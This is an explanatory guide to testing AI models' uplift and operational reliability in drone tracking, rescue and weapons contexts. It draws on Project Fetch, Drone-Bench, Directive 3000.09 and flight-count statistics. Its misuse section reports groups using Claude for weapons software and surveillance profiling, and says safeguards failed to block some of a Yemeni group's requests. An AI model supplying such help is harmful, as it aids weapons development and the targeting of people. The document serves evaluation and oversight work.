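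Anthropic says that the simulations are meant to show the trajectory of capabilities, and that it already has evidence of real actors using models for this kind of work. It also notes that the tests distinguish weak models from strong ones, and expects progress on them to translate into real improvements. This is plausible because the better trackers in simulation also did better on real robots. But each of those comparisons involved only two systems, and the changes in ranking between Anthropic's own settings are a reason not to rely too heavily on this expectation.

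The navigation task would be the simplest to check outside the simulator. Testers could fly the finished programs between points over an empty field, with a safety pilot, and compare the arrival rates with those in the simulator. Wind and clean GPS would be enough for a first comparison. Similar rates would support using the simulator to test navigation, but not target recognition, which caused most of the trouble in the strike test.

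### Testing new conditions on purpose

Radar researchers make a useful distinction between familiar conditions and new ones. In *automatic target recognition*, software identifies objects such as vehicles from sensor data. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a widely used collection of radar images for this work, dating from the 1990s. Under its *standard operating conditions*, the training and test images are very similar, and the usual split changes the radar's viewing angle by only two degrees, from 17 to 15. Under *extended operating conditions*, the test images differ more by design, for example by using a viewing angle of 30 degrees or a different variant of the same vehicle.

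The standard score measures whether the software has learned the task at all, and the extended score gives some idea of whether it will still work when conditions change. Averaging the two scores would make it harder to judge either.

A tester could organise the office mission in the same way. The standard conditions would be the original office on another day. The extended ones might include a second office, dimmer lights, a colleague in similar clothes or a longer wait behind a partition. The tester should not adjust the software after seeing results from the second office, because that office would then no longer count as new and the tester would need a third.

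Anthropic ran a similar check on its photograph test. In addition to the main collection, it used pictures from after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, and found a similar distribution of results. This makes it less likely that the models did well only because they had seen the pictures before, but it doesn't show whether the results would hold in other conditions.

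Changing one condition at a time shows what caused a drop, but it can miss the effect of several changes together. The score of the drone that Bala and colleagues tested fell by 0.08 points with half a second of extra delay at the slowest speed, and by 0.11 at the highest speed without the extra delay. Adding these losses gives an expected score of 0.59 under both conditions, but the actual score was 0.44. A building may have dim light, a slow connection and a crowd on the same evening, so at least some of the test flights should combine them.

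## Comparing the model with people and existing tools

Suppose testers repeat the office mission in ten buildings, and a model's software finds and follows the right person in eight. This would show that the software works well beyond one office, but not that the model makes any difference. If a competent hobbyist with free software could also succeed in eight of the ten, the model would add little for anyone who can get a hobbyist's help, whether a stalker or a search-and-rescue team.

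*Uplift* is how much better a person or group does with the model than with the other tools available to them. Added risk and benefit both depend on uplift, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Drone-Bench's baseline doesn't provide this comparison, because Andon Labs' staff set it with the help of AI coding agents. Anthropic acknowledges that its simulated drone tests and its location tests don't measure uplift directly.

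### Four ways to attempt the same task

Testers can learn different things by having four groups attempt the same task. Ordinary software here includes search engines, free code and drones with a built-in follow function.

| Who attempts the task | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| People without special tools | How hard the task is to begin with |
| People with ordinary software | What is already possible without the model |
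| People with the model and ordinary software | Uplift, when compared with people who have only ordinary software |
| The model alone | How much of the work no longer needs a person |

Suppose 5% of people without special tools complete the office mission within a day, compared with 60% of those with ordinary software and 70% of those who also have the model. The model's uplift is 10 percentage points. A seller who credited it with the whole rise from 5% to 70% would be including the 55 points that come from ordinary software. Alone, the model succeeds in 40% of its attempts. That is lower than the 60% for people with ordinary software, but it may matter more to an operator who has nobody to do the work.

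A contest between a machine and experts doesn't measure uplift either. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that an autonomous drone beat three former human world champions. That is good evidence of how well the drone flies, but it doesn't show how much a general-purpose model would help someone build such a drone.

Uplift also depends on who gets the model. An experienced drone engineer might complete the mission 90% of the time with or without it, while a beginner might go from 1% to 3%. The beginner's small gain can matter because there are many more beginners than drone engineers. If 1,000 beginners try, there will be 30 successes instead of 10. If the model also makes the task look easy enough that 5,000 try, there will be 150 successes. An experiment that assigns everyone to attempt the task can measure the change in the success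 rate, but not the change in how many people would try.

### A robot dog, with and without Claude

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is a small uplift study that used a four-legged robot rather than a drone. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four and asked each team to get the robot to fetch a beach ball. None of the eight had extensive experience with robots. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own knowledge. The study compares people who have a model with people who have ordinary software, which is the right way to measure uplift.

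The teams began with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

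The team with Claude had its biggest advantage in connecting to the robot. There were several ways to connect, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method too soon and still had no connection by lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which probably narrowed the gap between the teams.

Claude helped more with some tasks than others. Once it had a video connection, the team without Claude was faster at writing its steering program, and it also worked out how to plot the robot's position sooner. But these times don't measure how good the programs were. The steering program written without Claude showed the operator only occasional still pictures, while the other team's showed live video and was much easier to use.

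Neither team completed the final task. The team with Claude got its robot to find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not to bring it back.

Two teams are too few to show that Claude doubles the speed of this kind of work. The members of each team worked together, so each team counts as one data point. If Claude had made no difference, the team with Claude would still have had a 50% chance of being the faster one.

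Eight people working alone could have given much stronger evidence. If Claude made no difference, the chance that the four people with it would all finish before the four without it would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight. Anthropic would have needed eight teams of four, or 32 people, to get equally strong evidence from the order in which teams finished.

The first stage shows how easily two teams can differ for reasons unrelated to Claude. The team with access to Claude was also faster with the manufacturer's controller, although it didn't use Claude for that. It happened to get the only standalone controller, while the other team had to download a phone app.

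The choice of participants probably made the difference larger. Anthropic's employees use Claude every day, and those who had to work without it said it felt strange. People who had never relied on an AI model would be less disoriented without one, and beginners would need time to learn to use one well. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI.

The observations of how the teams worked are more convincing than the ratio of their times. One team got stuck on a specific problem, and the other got past it by trying the options more efficiently. This makes it likely that Claude helped with unfamiliar hardware, though it is hard to say how much it would help other people or with other robots.

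### How many people an uplift study needs

A tester who wants a reliable estimate for the office mission would need far more participants. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. If people work alone, a common approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

A study needs about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 in each group. A small study can therefore reliably detect only a large uplift, and if it finds no difference, a modest uplift is still quite possible.

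The group without the model should have the best ordinary tools, including a drone that can already follow people. Otherwise, the model's measured benefit will include what a shop-bought product can do. Both groups should work during the same period, and the model version should stay fixed. Testers should record every hint and analyse beginners and engineers separately, since an average over both could hide a large uplift for beginners.

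### Opus 4.7 without a team

Before the first experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks on its own, but it got stuck connecting to the robot, as the team without Claude later did. The model would have scored very low if tested alone, even though a team using it finished in about half the time. Poor performance by a model alone is therefore weak evidence that it offers no uplift.

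*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated five of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task, and Opus 4.7 did the rest. The model's times are averages over three trials.

| | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five tasks |
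|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Three trials are enough to show that Opus 4.7 was much faster than the people on these tasks. It was at least ten times faster on every task, and its times varied little, apart from one slow trial at detecting the ball. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference as large as the one between 12 minutes and 264 minutes.

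Three trials are not enough to establish how reliable Claude is. Ilie and colleagues call it "quite reliable" on the tasks it can do, but even if all three trials succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 29% to 100%. The trials also used the same kind of robot and the same tasks, so they do not show how Claude would perform with a different robot or on different tasks.

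The comparison does not measure uplift, because the people and the model worked at different times. A team in 2026 could have given the whole job to Opus 4.7 and also finished in about 12 minutes. The closest thing to a comparison group is the 2025 team without Claude, which took 361 minutes on four tasks. That team started badly, and its time is a single result from one day, so the true time saving could be much smaller and still be very large.

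Opus 4.7 did not solve the final and hardest task either. It got the robot behind the ball and tried to knock it back to the start, but could not control it well enough. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers then wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think that current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software, but they did not show this.

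That part is somewhat like following the office worker, since the software has to keep correcting its movements as the situation changes. But the robot had to move the ball with its body, while a drone only has to keep its distance from the worker. Fable 5's software did that well in July, even though Opus 4.7 could not fetch a ball in June.

### What already exists without a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. People could make drones follow someone before the models in Drone-Bench existed.

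The three consumer drones in *FlyTrap* could track people, and so could the one that Bala and colleagues flew. A user typically selects someone on a screen, and the drone follows. If the office worker is in view at the start, a consumer drone can therefore do much of the "follow" part of the mission. But it does not usually have to recognise her from a photograph or find its way to another room.

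In March 2024, the engineers Luis Wenus and Robert Lukoszko adapted a small commercial drone to find people and fly towards them at full speed, according to Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours*. The drone could recognise faces at up to 10 metres. Wenus had started the project as a game. He posted a video of it as a warning and wrote that the work took "just a few hours".

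OpenAI did not release GPT-4o, the oldest model in Drone-Bench, until two months later. Skilled people therefore did not need any of the 15 models to combine face recognition with pursuit. But the evidence is the engineers' own account and a video, with no count of attempts or wrong matches. "A few hours" also leaves out the years they had spent learning to do such things. Live Science does not report whether a chatbot helped them write the code.

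The Purdue University drone that follows a runner among trees handles the part of the task in which obstacles hide the target. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin professor demonstrates AI-powered drone that follows person through dense forest* reports that Aniket Bera, who directs the laboratory responsible for the drone, posted a 44-second video of it on 24 October 2026. The drone needs neither GPS nor an internet connection, and when a tree blocks its view, it estimates which way the person is likely to go.

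Bera first claimed that his team had developed every layer of the drone from scratch. After the news site DroneXL noticed the names of open-source navigation tools from the University of Hong Kong in the video, Bera acknowledged that the project used several of them. He maintained that the new planning and perception methods were his team's own. Anyone can download open-source tools, so part of what the video shows was available to other people too, which matters when assessing uplift.

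Hindustan Times reported that a preprint, a paper released before peer review, would follow soon. Until the preprint appears, the video is evidence that the drone followed someone at least once. How many flights failed and how the drone would perform around several people are unknown. Hindustan Times also notes that nobody has publicly tested the drone in a real rescue.

Armed forces already use more advanced tools. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* describes Ukrainian drones that continue towards a target by themselves after an operator selects it, and cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 combat missions. A state with such a supplier has much less to gain from a model's help with tracking than a group without engineers or a supplier.

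As these examples show, experts and companies had already made drones follow people, so it is misleading to report that AI models made this possible. The model's contribution must be to change who can do it, how quickly, or with what equipment.

The model probably adds little for someone who only wants to follow a person already in view, because a consumer drone is cheaper and needs no programming. It could add more when the operator has an unusual drone or wants a combination of functions that no product offers. The robot dog is some evidence for this, since Claude helped most with connecting to unfamiliar hardware. But that robot was a well-documented commercial product, and a homemade drone with faulty wiring may be a very different problem.

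The model could also replace expertise. Burke's control station and Project Fetch do not show whether it can, because Burke is an electrical engineer and the Project Fetch teams were AI researchers and engineers. A better test would start with someone who can do neither the software nor the hardware work.

### A beginner with several chatbots

According to Mother Jones' *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026), reporter Matt Smith, who had "zero engineering background", spent 11 months trying to build a fully autonomous drone with only a handful of AI chatbots to guide him. The headline suggests that he succeeded.

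His own account, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, describes a less impressive result. After several crashes, he flew the drone by remote control and landed it softly. It then flew a programmed route by itself and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but it had no usable estimate of its height and crashed into the ground.

Smith spent only a day on the software for recognising and tracking a moving object, compared with months of trouble with the physical drone. However, he describes no flight in which the drone tracked anything, and software that follows an object while the camera sits on a workbench may fail when the camera shakes and turns in the air. His account is therefore evidence that a beginner can get tracking software from a chatbot, but not that the software would work in flight.

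The account also doesn't show how much the chatbots contributed. Smith consulted drone experts and paid people to help him, so the "only" in the Mother Jones summary is wrong. Some of their advice was bad too. We can't tell whether the chatbots got Smith further than he would have got without them, because there was no second beginner with the same money, time and hired help but no chatbots. They may have held him back at times, since a beginner who bought a finished drone could have had it following someone within a day.

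Smith also had a stake in the outcome, because he set out to make a documentary showing that almost anyone could obtain such a weapon. The Future of Life Institute, which produced the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* about killer drones, supported the Bulletin's publication. Smith's failure is easier to believe than a success would have been, because it contradicts the documentary's premise.

One person's failure doesn't show that beginners in general would fail. Smith's project also took 11 months, during which the models improved, so it doesn't test any particular model. But his difficulties fit those in Project Fetch, where Opus 4.7 wrote working software within minutes for a robot that somebody else had built. The model can help much less with a misplaced wire that it cannot see. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint on weapons development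 for now, and calls for research into whether models help people overcome it.

### What the misuse cases add

Smith wanted to find out what a malicious person could do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people whom the company caught using Claude for surveillance and weapons work between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on conventional weapons has six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, users were developing or designing weapons software. The other two involved procurement and intelligence gathering.

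The Yemeni group was working on several guided weapons and used Claude in place of human software engineers. The group fired a guided rocket in a field test and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong, so the test appears to have failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into use.

One of the Russian cases is closer to tracking people. A small team, probably freelancers, designed a swarm of attack drones meant to choose its own targets, including people. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the drones flew. In a separate surveillance case, a user linked to Iran built a tool with Claude that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora from public information. Someone was therefore using a model for the "find" step in practice, although Anthropic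 does not report how accurate the profiles were.

These cases have an advantage over every experiment above because the users had their own goals, equipment and deadlines. Some kept returning to Claude over many sessions, so they probably found it useful, at least for saving time. A laboratory study, such as one in which volunteers chase a beach ball, can't easily reproduce a weapons group's motivation.

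But the cases do not show how much the groups gained from using Claude. Anthropic here defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. In Project Fetch, a second team gave at least a rough idea of how people would do without Claude, but nobody can observe the Yemeni group working without it. That group might have hired programmers, used another company's model or taken a year longer, and the uplift would be different in each case.

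Anthropic reports that the users in the weapons development cases already had the relevant hardware and expertise. For them, Claude mainly replaced or sped up skilled software work. The cases are some evidence of uplift for experienced groups, but they do not show that a beginner could do the same. They are compatible with Smith's failure, since the Yemeni group could already build the hardware the software was meant to control.

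The failed rocket test is weak evidence about Claude's ability, because the fault may have been in the software or in a part of the rocket that had nothing to do with Claude. Weapons programmes that use no AI also have failed tests. The failure doesn't prove that models are useless for this work, just as the launch doesn't prove that Claude can build a missile.

Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. It says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. To judge how much Claude helps such groups, readers would need to know how many others tried something similar and failed. Six notable cases out of ten attempts would suggest that Claude is very helpful to them, whereas six out of 600 would suggest that most get little from it. Anthropic comes closer to giving such a number in a study of cyber misuse, which draws on 832 accounts it banned between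 March 2025 and March 2026, though these include only people it caught. It gives no similar count for weapons.

The report could also be biased in the other direction, because it leaves out people Anthropic did not catch. A careful group might hide its purpose better, or run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no company can see what it does. Anthropic also can't follow a project after banning the account. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, so it may have continued. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, so the report provides little evidence about what the strongest models would add.

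Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot*. The company could benefit from a report that makes Claude look powerful and its investigators look effective, but it could also lose customers or face legal trouble if the misuse looked too serious, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards failed to block some of the Yemeni group's requests is embarrassing, which makes it more credible than the company's general claims about impact.

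Anthropic notes that governments and United Nations panels have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Investigators could use a recovered rocket to confirm that the Yemeni programme exists and see how far it got, but they might still be unable to tell which code came from Claude or how long the group would have needed to write it without a model.

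## Testing for operational capability

A study might find that volunteers with an AI model are twice as likely as those without one to build a drone that can find someone in a test building. A rescue team considering the drone would still need to know whether it works in an unfamiliar building at night, with the team's own members operating it. Armed forces face the same kind of question whenever they buy equipment, and their testing methods are useful for much more than weapons.

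### Developmental and operational tests

A *developmental test* checks whether a system meets its specification. Engineers usually run it under controlled conditions so they can find and fix faults. For the office drone, they might check whether the detector recognises a face at five metres in normal light. An *operational test* checks whether the system does its job when typical users operate it under realistic conditions. A drone could pass every developmental test but fail an operational one because the specification left out dark corridors.

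Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users, together with an evaluation of the results. A simulation alone therefore can't be an operational test, and neither can a flight by the engineers who built a drone.

*Effectiveness* is how well the system accomplishes its mission. *Suitability* is how well users can operate it and keep it working in practice, which depends on things like breakdowns, maintenance, training and safety. If the office drone finds the worker on every flight but an engineer has to spend three hours preparing it each time, it is effective but unsuitable for a security guard. If any guard can launch it within a minute but it often follows the wrong person, it is easy to use but ineffective.

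In a memo of 28 September 2026, the Pentagon applied a similar idea to equipment for stopping hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the department must not count buying, testing or delivering such a system as a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely. That requires trained people and the right permissions as well as working hardware.

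Drone-Bench is much closer to a developmental test than to an operational one. Its sub-tasks have prepared inputs and a fixed standard, and engineers can see from the results what to improve. The flights with Fable 5's software added a real drone and a real office, but the people who designed the tasks also ran the flights. No security guard had to prepare the drone, interpret its behaviour or decide when to stop it.

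### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains the US rules for autonomy in weapons. Under its definitions, an *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A *semi-autonomous* one is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them and steer towards them by itself.

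The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones, so it would not apply to the office mission or to a search-and-rescue drone, but its testing rules are a useful list of what a claim of operational capability needs. Testing has to provide sufficient confidence that a system works as expected in realistic environments, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The system also has to finish its task within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or get more input from an operator. Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour.

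Directive 3000.09 does not set a minimum success rate. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that testers have assessed reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions. The standard depends on what could happen if the weapon attacked an unintended target. This is sensible, since a drone that might film the wrong person does not need to meet the same standard as one that might kill the wrong person. But a reader who learns that a weapon was "tested under Directive 3000.09" still does not know how often it works. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the directive's general testing rules.

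The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, confusing controls, lost communications and decoys as well as software bugs. A tester who excluded a flight because the operator pressed the wrong button would leave out the sort of failure an operational test should reveal. The definition also doesn't equate minimising failures with never engaging a target. Similarly, a rescue drone could avoid following the wrong person by following no one, so testers have to count missed people as well as mistakes.

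Operators are part of what is being tested because the same hardware can be used with different amounts of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Testing the Altius without an operator would not show how well it works as normally used, particularly if operators approve whatever the software suggests.

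Testing must also continue after a system enters use. Under the directive, software changes require new tests to check that critical safety features have not got worse. A weapon with senior approval needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. These requirements would be demanding for a drone that a general-purpose model controls in flight, because developers replace their models every few months. A program written by a model is easier to manage because it stays the same until someone changes it.

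These rules may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due in early September. No update had been publicly reported by the beginning of December. The 2023 text is probably still in force, but it is worth checking before relying on it.

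It is also unclear how closely the department follows its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of 10 officials who worked on 10 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The department has more than 300 AI projects and some of the 10 were at an early stage, so these answers do not show how common the problem is. But without monitoring, nobody would notice when conditions no longer matched those in the tests.

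### Demonstrations and results in use

A good system can disappoint in the field. In 2022, the US Army chose a drone made by the American company Skydio for its soldiers. According to the Wall Street Journal's *How American Drones Failed to Turn the Tide in Ukraine* (2024), the company sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine, where Russian electronic warfare made them fly off course and get lost. Skydio's chief executive acknowledged that the drone had not been very successful at the front.

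The Army's choice may still have been reasonable for the conditions it had in mind. A result obtained without heavy jamming is weak evidence of performance under it, which is why the directive requires tests against opponents who respond. The newspaper's account doesn't include a loss rate, so we can't tell from it how much worse the drones did.

Success in war is also hard to measure. According to Anthropic, the operator of a current Ukrainian attack drone can select a target and let onboard software guide the drone over the last few hundred metres. This helps because jamming often cuts the video link near the target. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimates that automated guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

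These are among the most specific public figures, but they are an analyst's estimates, not the results of a published trial with counted launches. Even if the improvement is real, the percentages could be misleading. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 get close enough for the software to take over, and 40 of those hit their targets. The software's success rate is 80%, but only 40% of the drones launched hit their targets. Operators may also choose automated guidance for targets that are easier to see, which would make it look better than it is. A fair comparison would randomly assign the two kinds of drone to similar missions and count every launch.

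Even an accurate figure would apply only to those drones and their operators. It would not show how well a general-purpose model could write such software, or whether the software could tell one person from another.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic rejected changes to a Pentagon contract that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The refusal alone isn't evidence about reliability, because a company could object to such uses even if its model never made a mistake. But in its reply to the Vals study in November, Anthropic said that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

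This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that its models can write working software for simulated attack drones. A model can write a program that works under some conditions and still not be reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. But Anthropic's statement doesn't set a threshold for reliability, so nobody can say which future result would show that a model had become reliable enough.

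### How many flights a claim needs

Once testers have chosen a threshold, they can work out the smallest number of flights that could support it. Suppose they want to show that a drone succeeds at least 90% of the time. If its true success rate were exactly 90%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.9^n, and for a worse drone it would be lower. The testers need enough flights to make this chance no more than 5%:

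0.9^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9) = 28.4

To show with 95% confidence that a drone is at least 90% reliable, testers need 29 flights without a failure. A drone with reliability below 90% would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The same calculation gives 59 flights for 95% reliability and 299 for 99%.

A rule that allows no failures can reject good drones. A drone that succeeds 98% of the time has only a 56% chance of completing 29 flights without a failure. Testers can allow a failure or two if they plan for more flights.

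| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | No failures allowed | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 flights | 46 flights | 61 flights |
| At least 95% | 59 flights | 93 flights | 124 flights |
| At least 99% | 299 flights | 473 flights | 628 flights |

With 61 flights and two failures allowed, the same drone with a 98% success rate has an 88% chance of passing. The extra 32 flights make the testers much less likely to reject it because of bad luck.

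The testers have to choose a row and column before they start. Suppose they plan 29 flights, see one failure and carry on to 46 as if that had been the plan. A drone with a true rate of 90% now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from about 5% to about 7%. Repeating the entire series raises the chance even more. If the testers run up to five series of 29 flights and report the first one without a failure, that drone has a 21% chance of passing.

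Testers can repair a drone after a failure, but the repaired version is a different system, so they have to restart the count, preferably in buildings that did not influence the repair.

These numbers also assume that each flight is an independent example of the missions the claim covers. This assumption causes the most trouble in practice, because flying again in the same building is much easier than flying in a new one.

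### Why new buildings matter more than extra flights

Suppose the drone's software always works in 70% of buildings and never works in the other 30%, perhaps because they have glass walls. If testers make ten flights in one randomly chosen building, there is a 70% chance that all ten succeed, because every flight after the first repeats its result. If they make one flight in each of ten randomly chosen buildings, the chance that all ten succeed is only 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the test is almost certain to reveal the problem.

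Real software is rarely this consistent, but extra flights in one building still have limited value. Let *B* be the variance in success rates between buildings, and *W* the average variance of single flights within a building. For *b* buildings with *m* flights in each, the variance of the average result is:

B ÷ b + W ÷ (b × m)

More flights in the same buildings reduce only the part with W. More buildings reduce both parts.

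For example, suppose the drone succeeds 95% of the time in half of all buildings and 65% of the time in the rest. Its overall success rate is 80%, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.1375. Ten flights in one building give an estimate of the overall rate with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. One flight in each of ten buildings reduces this to about 13 points. A thousand flights in one building would still leave an error of about 15 points, because repeated flights in the same building don't reduce the error caused by differences between buildings.

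If a drone flies once in each of ten buildings and fails in three, the testers can't tell whether it would always fail in those three or was just unlucky. The difference matters to a rescue team, because trying again could work only if the first failure was bad luck. A second flight in each of the three buildings would help to show which it was, as long as the testers don't use it to replace the original result.

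Flying a drone repeatedly in one building is the right approach if the claim concerns only that building, as when a factory's managers want a drone for emergencies there. It is also an easy way to find loose parts and software bugs before taking the drone elsewhere.

### A staged test for search and rescue

In a lawful version of the office mission, one worker is missing after an evacuation, and a rescue team has her photograph. The drone has to find her in the building and track her until rescuers reach her. The following plan shows how testers could build up to a claim about such missions. The percentages are illustrative, and a real rescue service would need to choose its own.

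Before the first run, the testers should freeze the software version and write down what counts as success. They might require the drone to find the right person within ten minutes and stay with her until a rescuer arrives, without touching anyone or getting help from its developers. In some missions the person should be absent. The drone then succeeds only if it reports that it has not found her, since a false sighting could send rescuers into a dangerous part of the building. An abandoned mission counts as a failure, but testers should record it separately from one in which the drone follows the wrong person, which does more harm.

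| Stage | Runs | Pass rule | Claim, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulations | One run in each of 124 simulated buildings | At most two failures | The software succeeds in at least 95% of simulated missions like these |
| One real site | 29 flights in one building | No failures | The drone succeeds in at least 90% of missions in this building under the tested conditions |
| Several unseen sites | One flight in each of ten buildings | No failures | The drone succeeds in at least 74% of missions in buildings of this type |
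| Typical users | 29 missions, each with a different team and building | No failures | Typical teams succeed in at least 90% of missions under these realistic conditions |

In the simulations, *held-out* means that nobody used the test buildings while developing the software. Anthropic's navigation test had only five held-out flights for each program. Even five successes out of five would support a reliability of only about 55%, so the rescue test needs many more flights. Extra simulated runs take little effort, so it is also reasonable to require a higher success rate here than on real flights. No one can get hurt at this stage, but the testers still need permission to use anyone's photograph and should keep the software disconnected from real drones.

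At the first real site, the testers should vary the day, the volunteer and her position, because they would learn little more from 29 identical flights than from one. Volunteers need to know that the drone will film them and match their faces, and they should be able to leave at any time and have their pictures deleted. People who merely walk past can't give informed consent, so it is simplest to fly when the building is otherwise empty. The drone needs propeller guards and a limit on where it can go, and a safety pilot must be able to stop it. If the pilot has to take over, the mission counts as a failure. The flights also have to comply with local aviation and privacy law.

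Ten successes in ten at unseen sites rule out only success rates below about 74%. That figure is lower than the 90% from a single building, but it supports a much broader claim. The testers should draw the ten buildings at random from a list of, say, offices in the region. If they pick friends' offices, the buildings may all be modern and tidy, and the result will apply only to offices like those. Each owner has to agree, and the safety pilot needs to inspect the building in advance, but the developers should not see it or adjust the software to suit it.

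The testers should provide a video of the building, as Drone-Bench does, only if the intended users would have one. If the team would have to record it first, the ten minutes should include the recording.

The user test is the first that could support a claim of operational capability. Rescue workers who had no part in the project should receive the normal training and equipment, then run the mission without the developers present. The conditions should resemble a real call-out, with poor light, noise, weak radio links and other people moving around. Some volunteers should lie on the floor or sit behind furniture, because a missing worker may not be standing in view. Everyone who could appear on camera should be a consenting volunteer or a member of the rescue service. Testers can use harmless theatrical smoke but should never create a real hazard.

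Testers can also use the teams to assess suitability, by recording how long each team takes to get the drone ready, how often the drone needs repair and whether the team understands its alerts. They could require every team to have the drone in the air within five minutes. Under that rule, a drone that found all 29 people but took an hour to prepare would fail the test despite being effective.

Finding 29 teams may be too difficult. If only six are available and each flies five missions in different buildings, the testers will have 30 missions but only six examples of how teams use the drone. They could still learn a lot about the buildings, but the claim about typical teams would be much weaker. For the same reason, the teams should not all come from the city's best-equipped fire station. Some missions should also use the teams' normal search methods, for comparison.

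Success in these tests would not show that the drone is safe. Even if none of the 68 missions in the three stages with real flights led to a collision, the true collision rate could still be around 4%, which is far too high for a drone that flies close to injured people. Showing a rate below 1% would take at least 299 flights without a collision. Until then, safety has to come mainly from a light drone, protected propellers and a person who can stop it.

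The final result would also apply only to rescue, not to following people in general. A missing worker usually wants to be found, and nobody is likely to jam the drone. A team that passed every stage of the rescue test would still need a new test with people trying to get away before making any claim about finding them.

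## Reporting a pilot to developers and evaluators

Suppose a rescue service reports that "the AI found the missing person in eight of ten flights". An engineer at the company that makes the model couldn't tell from this which version wrote the software, whether the testers left out earlier flights, or whether someone repaired the code halfway through. If she repeated the test and got four out of ten, she wouldn't know whether the original result was a fluke or whether she had run a different test.

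### A checklist for small tracking tests

A technical report on a tracking pilot should include:

1. The exact model version, the dates of the runs, and settings such as how long the model could reason before answering.
2. The software around the model, the tools it had and how often it used them, and everything the testers supplied, such as maps or photographs.
3. The number of attempts, what the model learned after each one, and any human help.
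4. The scoring rule and the result of every run, including crashes, refusals and runs that the testers excluded.
5. Who produced the baseline, with what tools, in how many hours and after how many tries.
6. The number of real flights, and how the testers chose the ones in any video.
7. Which safeguards were on.
8. How hard the testers worked to get the model's best performance, and whether every model got the same treatment.
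9. Who paid for the test, designed it, ran it and published it.

Some of these items can change what a score means, even if they look like formalities. In Anthropic's test of locating people from their posts, the Claude models used the optional search tool for more than 99% of users, but Kimi K3 used it for only 57%. K3's median error of 26.4 kilometres therefore partly reflects when it searched. K3 still did better than Claude Sonnet 5, so it is hard to say how much searching more often would have helped.

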